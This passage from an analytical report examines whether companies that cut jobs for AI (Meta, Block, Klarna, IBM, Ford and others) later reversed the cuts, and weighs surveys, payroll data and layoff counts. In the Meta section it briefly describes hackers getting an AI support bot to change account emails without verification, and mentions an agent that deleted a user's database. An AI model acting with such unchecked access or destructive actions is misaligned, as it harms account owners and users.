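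Gergely reports that Meta also reassigned 20% to 30% of the engineers on infrastructure and product teams to producing training data for AI, at about the time of the layoffs. Some teams that shrank by 30% to 40% struggled with their workload, and he spoke to teams that had lost key engineers whose knowledge nobody else had. TechSpot, a technology news site, puts the loss in some engineering units at up to 30% by the end of May. Teams had to manage without the people who moved to AI training, but a company headcount would not show this loss because those people still worked at Meta.

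In June, hackers took over prominent Instagram accounts, including the dormant Obama White House account, by asking Meta's AI support bot to change the email addresses on them. The bot could do this without checking who was asking, so it had too much access, much like the agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database. Meta might have made the same mistake even if it had kept all its engineers.

Staff resistance may also have played a part in the retreat. Meta had required US employees to accept software that recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements so that AI agents could learn to use a computer, and many concluded that they were training their replacements. The share of staff with a favourable view in Meta's internal survey fell from 74% to 55%, and labour organising spread. Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused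 restructuring plan* plausibly suggests that the disappointing agents and the backlash together explain it. If so, the cancelled wave is not clear evidence that AI failed, because Zuckerberg might have cancelled it even if the agents had done well.

Meta paused the tracking and let some engineers return from AI training to their old teams, but it did not reverse the May cut. It listed 75,472 employees at the end of June, including about 8,000 who were leaving. By the end of September it had 66,775, 15% fewer than a year before (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), so it cannot have rehired many people over the summer. At least 11 units had also adopted the pods of three to five people from the original plan.

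Meta's revenue rose 26% in the third quarter. That doesn't show that the smaller staff was enough, because Meta earns its money from advertising on services it built long ago, and neglected systems take time to fail. The evidence for the plan is strong, since Meta confirmed the main points. The evidence on its effects is weaker, because it comes from internal posts whose terms Reuters' readers can't check, and Meta declined to comment on the figures.

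### Block's good results

In late February 2026, Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, cut more than 4,000 of the company's just over 10,000 jobs. Block owns Square, which handles payments for shops, and Cash App, a consumer app for payments, banking and loans. Dorsey argued that a much smaller team could do more and do it better with the AI tools Block was building. Only a few of those who lost their jobs are publicly known to have returned, one of them after Block called the dismissal a "clerical error".

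Dorsey reported his first results in a May letter to shareholders, part of Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US stock market regulator. By mid-April, engineers were making over 2.5 times as many changes to live code per person as in January. The rate of incidents after a change was more than 70% lower in the first quarter than a year earlier. An AI tool called Builderbot made 15% of the changes, with a person deciding only whether to release them.

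The rise in changes per engineer partly depends on who left. Suppose a team has five engineers who make three changes a week and five who make one, for an average of two. If the company dismisses the five who make one, the average rises to three, a 50% gain, although nobody works faster and the team makes five fewer changes a week. Those five may have been mentoring newcomers or looking after backups. The choice of who left is unlikely to explain a rise to 2.5 times by itself, and better tools must account for a good part of it.

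Block's incident figure has the same weakness as Meta's ratio. Meta's incidents per code change fell by 56%, but its total incidents rose by 40% because it made 3.2 times as many changes. If Block's changes had grown as much, a 70% lower rate would mean only 4% fewer incidents. Block didn't cut staff until two thirds of the way through the quarter, so most of the improvement happened while it still had over 10,000 employees. Dorsey added that the rate kept improving in the two months after the cut. That is encouraging, but many hidden faults take longer than that to show.

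Square, which Block owns, released 130 features in the first half of the year, more than three times as many as a year earlier, according to VectorShift, which published a summary and transcript of Block's August earnings call. This is the best evidence in Block's favour, because it measures what customers received, which grew slowly at Meta. However, Block decides what counts as a feature, and two of the six months came before the cut. Tools it had been building since 2024 might have raised output just as much without the cut. On the same call, Block said code changes per engineer had risen 150% since January. That is again 2.5 times the January level, so this measure seems to have levelled off after April.

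Dorsey told analysts that Block was "definitely on track". Adams (2026), in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, reports that Dorsey thinks other businesses can copy the strategy.

Block's profits have grown too, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with engineers. Gross profit, which is revenue minus direct costs, was 22% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, and adjusted operating income was up 92%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) credits the rise in operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, report that losses on loans and other transactions rose by 65.6% to $601.7 million. Gross profit, which is counted before those losses, grew by about $580 million while the losses grew by about $240 million, so the extra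 losses used up about two fifths of the extra gross profit.

The adjusted figures also leave out restructuring and legal costs. Block's unadjusted operating income fell from $484 million to $447 million in the second quarter, while the adjusted figure set a record (SiliconANGLE, *Block shares slip despite second-quarter beat and raised 2026 guidance*, 2026).

Block's preferred measure of efficiency is gross profit per employee. Estrada (2026), in *Why Block's COO is tracking ‘gross profit per employee’*, reports that it was about $500,000 in 2019 and that Block expects AI to double it to $2 million. The target is within reach, since Block's forecast gross profit of $12.63 billion for 2026 comes to about $2.1 million for each of its roughly 6,000 people. But the cut raises the measure by two thirds even if AI has no effect, because Block divides its profit among fewer people. Gross profit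 growth of 22% accounts for the rest of the doubling. Estrada also notes that many people suspected Block of correcting its pandemic hiring spree.

商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) reports that the cost of product development, which covers much of the engineering work, fell by 11% in the third quarter, to $636 million. The article takes this as a sign that AI is filling the gap left by the staff. But the saving is small next to the 40% cut in the workforce. The cuts may have fallen mainly on other departments, or higher pay for those who stayed and spending on AI tools may have used up much of the saving.

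People outside Block's payroll also did some of the added work. Block expanded its own field sales team in the first quarter, and by the summer it had more than 200 partner organisations selling Square's products. The partners' salespeople contribute to the growth in Square's profit but aren't counted in Block's headcount.

So far, Block has published nothing that contradicts Dorsey. The company is releasing more features, which counts in his favor. But outsiders don't have a list of the work those 4,000 people did and who does it now.

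### IgniteTech and Salesforce stand by their cuts

IgniteTech, an American business software company, cut a much larger share of its staff. Its chief executive, Eric Vaughan, told Fortune in August 2025 that he had replaced nearly 80% of the staff between 2023 and early 2024 and would do it again. Many people have cited this as proof that AI can replace a software company's workforce.

Vaughan gave a different reason for the dismissals. He had ordered everyone at IgniteTech to spend Mondays working only on AI projects and had put about a fifth of the payroll into training. Many employees resisted, technical staff most of all. He decided that changing minds was harder than teaching skills, so he dismissed those who would not go along and replaced them with willing people rather than with AI.

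Vaughan supported the decision by pointing out that IgniteTech had launched new AI products, including a tool that answers email, and had ended 2024 with a profit margin near 75% before interest, tax and depreciation. Fortune saw the headcount figures, but the company is private, so outsiders cannot check the margin in published accounts. The high margin is also less surprising because IgniteTech belongs to a group that buys established business software and runs it with small remote teams, and the group aimed for very high margins long before chatbots existed.

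The business model also means that profit can take a long time to show whether the cut was safe. A firm that has kept its records in one system for fifteen years cannot leave in a month, even if support gets worse. IgniteTech's customers could have been unhappy throughout 2024 and still have paid for most of 2025. The case supports the claim that a small team can keep established software profitable, but it provides hardly any evidence about how much of the work AI does.

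Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, came closer to claiming replacement. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI agents had let him reduce customer support from 9,000 people to about 5,000. Salesforce said it no longer needed to fill many support vacancies and had moved hundreds of people to other departments, so not all of the 4,000 were dismissed. The agents answered about half of the support conversations. Because that work can be measured, this claim is easier to believe than Vaughan's. But Salesforce sells the same agents to other companies, so it has a strong incentive to present its own support department as a success.

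### Ford's 350 engineers

In June 2026, Ford announced that it had hired or promoted about 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control performed worse than it expected. Many headlines turned this into a story in which Ford fired its engineers, replaced them with AI and then begged them to come back.

Bussewitz (2026), in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*, describes the 350 people at Ford as "hired or promoted". Some were former Ford employees, some came from elsewhere, and others were promoted from within. They took up these positions over about three years, or roughly ten a month, in a company of about 170,000 people. The announcement does not show that Ford had dismissed any of them to make room for AI.

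Ford did cut engineers earlier. In August 2022 it eliminated about 3,000 office and contract jobs, mainly in North America and India, and in early 2023 it announced thousands more cuts in Europe, many of them in product development. It attributed the cuts to its costs and the move to electric cars. The 2022 cuts came three months before ChatGPT was released, so a chatbot can't have been the reason for them. The headline may have been easy to believe because Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, predicted in 2025 that AI would replace half of all office workers in the United States.

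"Automated quality systems" look for defects and have little to do with coding agents. Ford uses two on its assembly lines, AiTriz and MAIVIS, both built by its own engineers. Cameras, often ordinary smartphones on stands, photograph a car as it passes, and an AI model checks whether a part is missing, wrong or slightly out of place. Workers can then fix the fault before the next part covers it up.

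A camera can detect that a plug is only halfway into its socket, but to prevent the fault, somebody has to ask why a worker can push the plug in halfway without noticing, and perhaps redesign it so that it clicks. An engineer who dealt with a similar plug on a truck in 2009 will think of this sooner than a new graduate, and may be the only person who remembers what went wrong with the first redesign. This is tacit knowledge of the kind Polanyi described, and inspection images contain very little of it.

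Ford had good reason to want these veterans. It issued more than 150 recalls in the United States in 2025, about twice the previous annual record for any carmaker. Most recalls concern cars designed years earlier, so the number isn't evidence that AI made Ford's cars worse or that the veterans have made them better.

Ford still uses AI for quality control. A spokesperson told Bussewitz that AI, together with the engineers' expertise, had been "an important part of our quality gains". This is Ford's own account, and no one has separated the engineers' effect from the cameras'. It is still decent evidence that inspection tools did not make experienced engineers unnecessary at one carmaker. Ford never said that AI had replaced the work, so this is not a reversal in the usual sense.

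### Customer service at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled two thirds of the company's customer service chats in the assistant's first month. Klarna said the assistant resolved requests in under two minutes, compared with eleven before, and did the work of 700 full-time agents.

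Klarna had been using about 3,000 of those agents, most of them employed by outside contractors. By Klarna's own count, AI replaced 700 of them, or 23%. It would have replaced 2,000 if two thirds of the chats had been two thirds of the work. Part of the gap comes from phone calls and other work outside the chats, and part is probably because the assistant took the easiest questions.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. The reversal was widely publicized but small, with only two people in the first trial. Klarna also kept using its AI assistant, and in November 2025 credited it with the work of 853 agents, more than before the reversal.

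Klarna's workforce shrank over the same period, from about 5,500 people at the end of 2022 to roughly 3,400 two years later, mainly because it stopped replacing people who left. Many reports conflate this drop with the 700 agents, who were never on Klarna's payroll. The 853 figure is Klarna's own calculation and counts hypothetical people, and the fall in quality is Siemiatkowski's judgement, not a published measurement. Klarna's experience supports the modest claim that AI can take over a large share of simple chats while the company still has too few people for the rest.

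In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs because a new voice bot was answering customers. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal and argued that calls were rising. The bank was offering staff overtime and had told team leaders to answer the phones.

In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It admitted that its assessment had not "adequately considered all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The 45 people could keep their jobs, move to other jobs or leave with a payment.

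The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week should have raised doubts from the start. If a call takes ten minutes, including the notes afterwards, 2,000 calls take about 330 hours, the work of nine or ten people. Cutting 45 jobs would have made sense only if the average call took about 47 minutes. This is true even if the union was wrong that calls were rising. The bank may have expected the bot to improve quickly, but if so, it cut the jobs before that happened.

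Few other employers have admitted in writing that the jobs they cut were still needed. The bank did so because a union challenged the cut and the bank had to justify it. Many companies face no such challenge, and a department that quietly pays for overtime will not make the news.

### IBM and the 8,000 jobs

In 2025 a story spread online that IBM had laid off 8,000 people, mostly in HR, replaced them with AI, and then had to hire as many again. The story appears to combine two real statements made two years apart.

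In May 2023, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or pause hiring for office jobs that didn't involve customers. He said he could see AI and automation replacing 30% of these roughly 26,000 jobs, or about 7,800, within five years. In May 2025 he told the Wall Street Journal that AI agents had taken over the work of a couple of hundred HR employees, and that IBM had used the savings to hire more programmers and salespeople.

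The HR work was mostly answering questions with a definite answer, such as how much holiday an employee has left, and handling requests for standard documents. IBM says its assistant, AskHR, deals with 94% of routine requests. People handle the rest, including sensitive matters such as a complaint about a manager. This is the clearest example among the seven firms of AI taking over a well-defined task, and IBM has not reversed it.

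Two hundred jobs in two years is far below the pace of Krishna's forecast of 7,800 in five. His forecast also included departing employees IBM doesn't replace, so the true total is probably higher than 200, but nobody outside IBM can say by how much.

IBM has since said that it will triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, though it did not publish the number it was tripling. The new hires will include software developers, who will spend less time on routine coding and more with customers, and HR staff, who will step in when the chatbot cannot help.

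IBM's workforce fell from about 288,000 at the end of 2022 to 282,000 a year later and 270,000 at the end of 2024, according to its annual reports. Krishna's claim that total employment had gone up may have referred to the US, particular departments or the first months of 2025. The HR jobs that AI took over account for roughly one in ninety of the 18,000 or so jobs lost across the company over those two years.

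## How common are reversals, and has AI reduced engineering jobs overall?

Of the seven companies, only Commonwealth Bank and Klarna reversed at least part of a cut they had attributed to AI. Seven well-known cases can't show how common reversals are. In surveys, between a third and two thirds of employers that cut jobs for AI report rehiring. Payroll records suggest a much lower rate, though they measure something slightly different.

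### What employers and workers report

Four companies that sell services to employers paid for the five surveys behind most of the numbers in circulation. Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, paid for two. It published the first in *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025), and TechIntelPro's *Orgvue Research* (2026) carries Orgvue's announcement of the second. Human Resources Director's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts* covers a survey by Careerminds, which helps companies manage layoffs. Joshua Hong's *‘AI rebounding’* (Fortune, 2026) covers the other two, by the recruitment agency Robert Half and by SHL, which sells tests for assessing staff.

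| Survey | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Orgvue, February–March 2025 | 1,163 leaders of mostly large organisations | 39% made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of those admitted "wrong decisions" |
| Orgvue, September 2025 | 300 US HR managers | 32% of organisations that cut jobs to save money through AI had to rehire |
| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 HR professionals who had made layoffs in the past year | 68% of companies with AI-led layoffs had refilled at least a quarter of the jobs |
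| Robert Half, published July 2026 | US hiring managers | 32% of those whose companies cut jobs because of AI later reinstated the same or similar ones |
| SHL, June–July 2026 | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK | 19.1% of the Americans said AI had replaced them and their employer then asked them back |

Orgvue and Robert Half both report 32%, but they count companies, not jobs. A company that refilled one of 200 cut jobs counts as much as one that refilled all 200. Careerminds asked how many of the jobs came back, and the answers imply that the average company refilled between 26% and 60% of them.

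In the Careerminds survey, two thirds of companies refilled at least a quarter of the jobs, while in the other two surveys only a third refilled any. These results can't both be true of the same kind of company, so the wording or the choice of respondents must make a large difference. According to the announcement that Innovative Human Capital reproduces, Careerminds collected its 600 answers in three days. Everyone surveyed had made layoffs within the past 12 months, yet 2.1% said they had waited more than a year before rehiring, which is possible only if they were thinking of earlier layoffs.

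People Matters' *AI layoffs backfire as 33% of companies lose critical skills and expertise* reports that, in the Careerminds survey, rehiring cost more than the layoffs had saved at nearly 31% of the companies and cancelled out the savings at another 42.4%, leaving about a quarter that saved money. Just over a fifth said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems, though headlines rarely mention these more favourable answers.

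Rehiring doesn't always mean that AI failed. In Robert Half's survey, 40% of the managers who reinstated jobs said the work needed knowledge of the organisation that AI couldn't replace, but 39% said demand had grown. Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* lists eight reasons from the Canadian version, each chosen by between 33% and 38% of respondents. These figures are too close together to show which reason matters most.

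All four sponsors gain if employers worry about careless layoffs. In its announcement, Careerminds recommends its own software for mapping employees' skills, and SHL argues that employers should assess their staff better. Their interest is a reason to want other evidence, but it doesn't make the answers false.

### How "wrong decisions" became "regret"

Orgvue reported on 29 April 2025 that 55% of the leaders who had made people redundant admitted making "wrong decisions about those redundancies". This seems to be the source of the best-known figure on reversals, that 55% of companies regret laying people off for AI. In *‘We Acted Too Quickly’*, an article published within three weeks on the news site TechRepublic, Shein (2025) reported Orgvue's finding as 55% regretting the decision.

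A leader who dismissed the wrong six people out of sixty, or handled the process badly, has made wrong decisions about redundancies but may not want all sixty back.

That autumn the research firm Forrester published its forecasts for the coming year, and ITPro reported that Forrester had "noted" the 55%. By August 2026, The Next Web's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* was crediting the finding to Forrester and applying it to employers in general. Forrester's own public summary, *Predictions 2026*, doesn't contain the figure. Forrester very probably took it from Orgvue, which had already published the same number on the same subject. An article that cites both firms is therefore probably citing one survey twice.

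Later accounts also left out the denominator. Only 39% of Orgvue's respondents had made anyone redundant because of AI, so the leaders who admitted wrong decisions were 21% of the sample, or about 250 people.

### Thirty million workers asked back

SHL's result is the hardest of the five to believe. About 160 million Americans have jobs, and 19.1% of them is about 30 million people, roughly 140 times the number of job cuts that US employers have attributed to AI since 2023. Those cuts are counted by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It found 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026. By the end of November, the total since it began tracking them in 2023 had reached 214,218, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

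Challenger's count leaves out unannounced cuts, so it is certainly too low. But US employers lay off or dismiss only about 20 million people a year for any reason, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If the 30 million had all lost their jobs since the start of 2023, AI would account for more than two in five of all layoffs and dismissals in that period, and employers would have had to ask every one of those people back.

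The survey probably measures something looser. A respondent might reasonably say yes if AI took over one of her tasks and her manager later returned it to her, or if a client stopped sending her work, tried a chatbot and came back. Both may well have happened to many people. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), an essay on the survey, adds that respondents were reporting what they had been told about why their jobs ended, and that an invitation to return is not a completed rehire.

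Careless answers must also have contributed to SHL's result. Its respondents came from an online panel, and such panels can badly overstate rare events. In a 2022 Pew Research Center survey of one such panel, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The youngest workers in SHL's survey were also the most likely to report the unusual experience, at 24%, although young people may really be more affected. The stated margin of error of five points covers only random sampling error, not errors such as misread questions.

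The same doubt applies to what the returning workers say they want, such as the 51% who would ask for a substantial pay rise. According to SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026), that group is about 326 people, many of whom may never have lost a job.

### What payroll records show

Payroll records don't depend on what people remember or mean. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* reports an analysis by the workplace software company Visier of records for 2.4 million employees at 142 companies. About 5.3% of laid-off employees later returned to the same employer. That rate has been fairly steady since 2018, with a recent rise that Visier couldn't explain. Most of these returns are therefore ordinary rehiring of the kind companies did before ChatGPT.

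The gap between Visier's 5.3% and Careerminds' 26% to 60% is smaller than it looks because Visier counts former employees who are rehired, while Careerminds counts cut jobs that are refilled. If a company cuts 100 jobs and refills 40 of them with five former employees and 35 new people, its rate is 5% by Visier's measure and 40% by Careerminds'.

Visier's figure also covers layoffs of every kind, and employers attributed only about 5% of the cuts they announced in 2025 to AI. If 30% of the people in those AI-attributed cuts came back, along with 5.3% of everyone else, the overall rate would be 6.5%, a rise small enough to be mistaken for the unexplained one. So the payroll data make SHL's claim look even less plausible, but they don't rule out that employers often reverse AI cuts. To settle the question, someone would have to separate AI-attributed cuts from the rest, and payroll systems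 seldom record such precise reasons for layoffs.

### Forecasts that circulate as findings

The research firm Gartner has published both forecasts and findings on AI layoffs, and people often confuse them. Its best-known statement is a forecast, made in September 2026, that by 2029 companies would need to rehire 30% of the employees they had laid off and replaced with AI, often at a much higher cost (Gartner, 2026). The forecast is its analysts' judgement, and the announcement gives no data or method that would let anyone check it. *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026) covers the October version, which came with Gartner's planning framework for helping employers avoid the problem.

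Other forecasts use different units, so they can't confirm one another. According to Human Resources Director's *When AI redundancies backfire*, Gartner also expects half of the companies that attributed customer service cuts to AI to rehire for similar work by 2027. A company that cut 100 agents and rehired two would count. Forrester predicts that employers will quietly reverse half of AI-attributed layoffs, but the jobs will return offshore or at lower wages, which is hardly a reversal for an engineer who lost her job. Forrester still expects the US to lose 10.4 million jobs, or 6%, to AI by 2030, according to its *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*.

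In the third quarter of 2025, Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least a billion dollars that were testing or using AI agents or similar automation. About 80% reported workforce reductions. Gartner (2026) found that reductions were nearly as common among companies with high returns on the technology as among those with modest or negative ones, and concluded that layoffs free up budget but don't create returns.

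The finding is evidence against treating a layoff as proof that AI is paying off. But the conclusion goes further than the data, because Gartner asked each company only once and can't tell whether the cuts came before or after the returns. Cutting staff might raise returns, while companies with poor returns might cut more often because they need the money. These two effects could cancel out and produce the equal rates that Gartner found. Separating them would require following the same companies for several years and comparing them with similar companies that didn't cut.

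The survey also recorded whether companies had cut jobs, but four in five said they had, which leaves little to compare. The size of the cuts would be more informative. Gartner analyst Helen Poitevin told Fortune (Angelo, 2026) that the cuts looked like a "one-time exercise by many in small amounts".

Employers have so far been poor at forecasting how AI will affect their own headcount. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisations, and a year later 14% reported that it had. Two thirds saw little or no change. Now 39% expect reductions over the next year. They may be overestimating by a similar factor again, or the better agents of 2026 may make this forecast accurate.

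### How many cuts employers attribute to AI

Challenger's counts of job cuts attributed to AI have risen a great deal. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the totals for all announced cuts in the United States. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the AI counts for May and October, and 中财网 gives those for November and the year to date.

| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
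|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 54,836 | about 5% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | about 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 21% |

The monthly numbers jump because a few large companies dominate them, and because Challenger counts job cuts when the employer announces them, even if they happen years later. The thirtyfold drop between May and October and the rise in November therefore don't reflect changes in AI's ability to replace people. In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. If Challenger counted those cuts under AI, they could account for much of the month's figure.

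Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas as saying that insurers and consumer-product makers now cite AI as a reason for layoffs, "not just technology companies".

In a similar count, economists at Goldman Sachs found 208,000 AI-attributed layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026. Lichtenberg points out that this includes only cuts that a company announced and attributed to AI. If an engineer at the invoicing company resigns and an agent takes over her work, the company has one fewer engineer, but the count doesn't include the lost job.

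### Cuts that AI gets the blame for

The counts can also be too high, because an employer can blame AI for a cut it would have made anyway. In January 2026, Gartner estimated that only 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 followed productivity gains from AI. Visier's Andrea Derler calls AI a "very convenient explanation for layoffs", and Forrester calls the practice "AI-washing". Saying that agents now do the work lets a chief executive sound ahead of the competition instead of admitting that the company hired too many people in 2021.

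Layoff notices in New York State are a small test of whether AI is replacing whole departments. Since March 2025, employers filing the legally required notice of a mass layoff have had to say whether automation or AI contributed to it. By that summer, employers had filed hundreds of notices, and none had ticked the box. Some may have avoided it because a legal form carries more risk than a press release, but a company that had really replaced a department with AI would have had to tick it.

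Employers also have reasons to hide AI's role in job cuts. One chief executive faced threats against his family after announcing large cuts because of AI, Human Resources Director reports. Unions may also fight such cuts, as they did at Commonwealth Bank. Employers can therefore understate AI's role as well as overstate it, and nobody has measured how far the two errors offset each other.

A third possibility is that a company cuts engineers to free up money for AI, even though AI has taken over none of their work. Engineers dismissed to pay for a data centre have in a sense lost their jobs to AI, but someone still has to cover their on-call shifts. Andy Challenger said in April that AI was replacing the budget for these roles, whether or not it was replacing the jobs themselves. Goldman forecasts that global spending on AI equipment and buildings will exceed a trillion dollars in 2026.

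Gartner's 1% is now out of date, since the agents of 2026 can do far more than the tools of early 2025. But it would be rash to count all 142,393 of this year's cuts as jobs replaced by AI. S&P Global concludes that AI alone can't explain recent reductions and that other factors were in many cases at least as important. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast want employers' plans to specify which work AI changes. Few announcements include that detail.

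### Are there fewer engineers, or fewer young ones?

AI's effect on total US employment is still small. In June, Goldman modeled the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects, which over a year is less than 0.1% of US employment. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports a weak month for hiring, but unemployment fell to 4%.

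Software engineering has fared worse, at least for people early in their careers. The most influential evidence comes from "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, which used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held steady or grown. Across all the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to the least exposed occupations. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate work, and did not appear where people mostly used it to help with their own work.

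Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, two economists at Harvard, found a similar pattern in 2025 in data on 285,000 US firms. At firms that had adopted generative AI, junior employment fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The adopters mainly hired fewer juniors rather than dismissing them, so most of this change would not appear in Challenger's count. However, Hosseini and Lichtinger classed firms as adopters if they had advertised for people to integrate AI, and such firms may differ from others in many ways.

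Other researchers have found very little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects on either larger than 1%. The Budget Lab at Yale compared changes in the US mix of occupations since ChatGPT's release with those in earlier periods of technological change, and in October 2025 it reported no clear disruption.

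Both sets of results may be correct. The United States has about 1.7 million software developers, roughly 1% of its workers. If a tenth of them are under 26, a 20% fall is 34,000 jobs, or 0.02% of national employment, which no measure of the whole economy would detect. The Danish study asked about chatbots, and hiring and dismissals work differently in Denmark than in the United States. It also followed people who already had jobs, so a graduate whom nobody hired would hardly show up in its data.

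AI is an unlikely cause of the early part of the decline in software job advertisements, because in late 2022 and 2023 it could complete a few lines of code but could not do a junior engineer's job. Advertisements on the recruitment site Indeed peaked in early 2022, at more than twice their pre-pandemic level, and were already dropping sharply when ChatGPT appeared that November. Interest rates had risen, companies had overhired during the pandemic, and a US tax change that took effect in 2022 made them spread the deduction for software development over several years. By mid-2025, advertisements were about a third below their pre-pandemic level.

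To account for this, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared younger and older workers at the same firm in the same month, which removes anything that affects the whole firm equally. The pattern also remained when they left out technology companies. But a firm that is short of money usually stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, and the people it would have hired are mostly young, so an ordinary slowdown can produce part of the same gap within a firm.

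The 2026 figures are more recent but less rigorous. Goldman finds that unemployment among young technology workers has risen above the rate for technology workers overall. It also finds weaker job growth and higher unemployment in industries that use more AI, although computing, which uses it most, also did much of the excess hiring. Technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts from January to November 2026, 16% more than in the same months of 2025, while announced cuts in all industries fell 41%. More than half of the overall fall came from the government, which had cut very heavily the year before. Many of the technology jobs cut were in sales or support.

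The Bureau of Labor Statistics still expects engineering jobs to grow overall. It projects 15% more software developers and testers between 2024 and 2034, but 6% fewer "computer programmers", a smaller group who mostly write code to other people's designs. Accountants and bookkeeping clerks show the same split. The Bureau bases its projections largely on past trends, so they would not reflect a sudden change in what agents can do.

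Payroll records for 2026 would help separate the effect of AI from that of the slowdown. If AI is responsible, the gap between younger and older developers should have widened quickly after November 2025, when agents became much better at coding, even at firms whose business was growing.

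## Why do companies misjudge what their staff do?

Commonwealth Bank had records of every call its staff answered, but it still cut 45 jobs it needed. So a lack of data is only part of the explanation. Some managers misunderstand the work or measure the wrong part of it. Others know roughly what they are cutting and have reasons to cut it anyway.

### The procedure and the work

To pay a supplier, a clerk compares the invoice with the order and the delivery note, and the company pays if they agree. *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) examines what happens when they don't. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in California, watched accounting staff work out from an incomplete file what the company owed a supplier. The finished file looked as if everyone had simply followed the procedure, and a manager reading it would have found no trace of this work.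 Suchman complained that designers of office systems understood the importance of procedures but ignored the work needed to carry them out.

In "Making Work Visible" (1995), Suchman argued that the further people are from a job, the simpler they tend to think it is. AcaWiki's short summary of the article adds that even scholars of work turned out to know little about how people do theirs. Blomberg, Suchman and Trigg spent time in a law firm before designing any technology for it, as they describe in *Reflections on a Work-Oriented Design Project*. Some of the lawyers thought indexing documents for lawsuits was mindless typing that could be sent abroad or given to a machine. The people who did the indexing spent their days making small judgements about what each document was and who had really written it.

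Safety researchers distinguish work-as-imagined, the picture other people have of a job, from work-as-done, what the job involves in practice. Erik Hollnagel, who did much to spread the terms, points out in *Can we ever imagine how work is done?* that people cannot avoid imagining other people's work, because nobody can plan or improve a job without some picture of it. A gap between the two is therefore normal, but it becomes dangerous when a manager treats the picture as a complete list of what staff do and starts cutting tasks from it.

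Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, add that no work is visible or invisible in itself, because people always see it through some indicator, such as a finished object or a sweating labourer. Talking About Organizations, a podcast about classic management texts, distinguishes three situations in their article. In the first, people see the product but not the worker. The invoicing company's customers get correct invoices every month and never think about who keeps them correct. In the second, people see the worker but not what she produces, as when an engineer spends a morning calming down two colleagues who disagree about a database. In the third, people see neither, which is roughly what happens when the board sees a team only as a row in a spreadsheet.

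The evidence that this leads to bad job cuts is mostly expert opinion. Betsy Summers, an analyst at Forrester, told Bussewitz that companies replacing people with AI often miss the work of building trust and holding a team together, because nobody accounts for it. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, told her that organisations spend too little time understanding their own workflows beforehand. Both are probably right, but neither said how many companies had made bad cuts for this reason.

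Distance is also a weaker explanation for software companies than for law firms, because many software managers used to be engineers, though they may remember the job as it was ten years ago. A manager in 2026 can also ask an agent to summarise who does what, which would narrow the gap a good deal for any work that left a record. However, *A Web on the Wind*, the introduction to the journal issue in which Star and Strauss published their article, warns that both revealing and concealing work can have drawbacks. Meta recorded its staff's keystrokes, and they would probably agree that revealing work can have drawbacks.

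### Prevention leaves nothing to see

If an engineer renews a security certificate on time, nothing happens, but if she forgets and the website goes down, the person who fixes it gets thanked in the next staff meeting. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, used case studies of industrial companies to build a theory of failed improvement programmes around this difference in credit.

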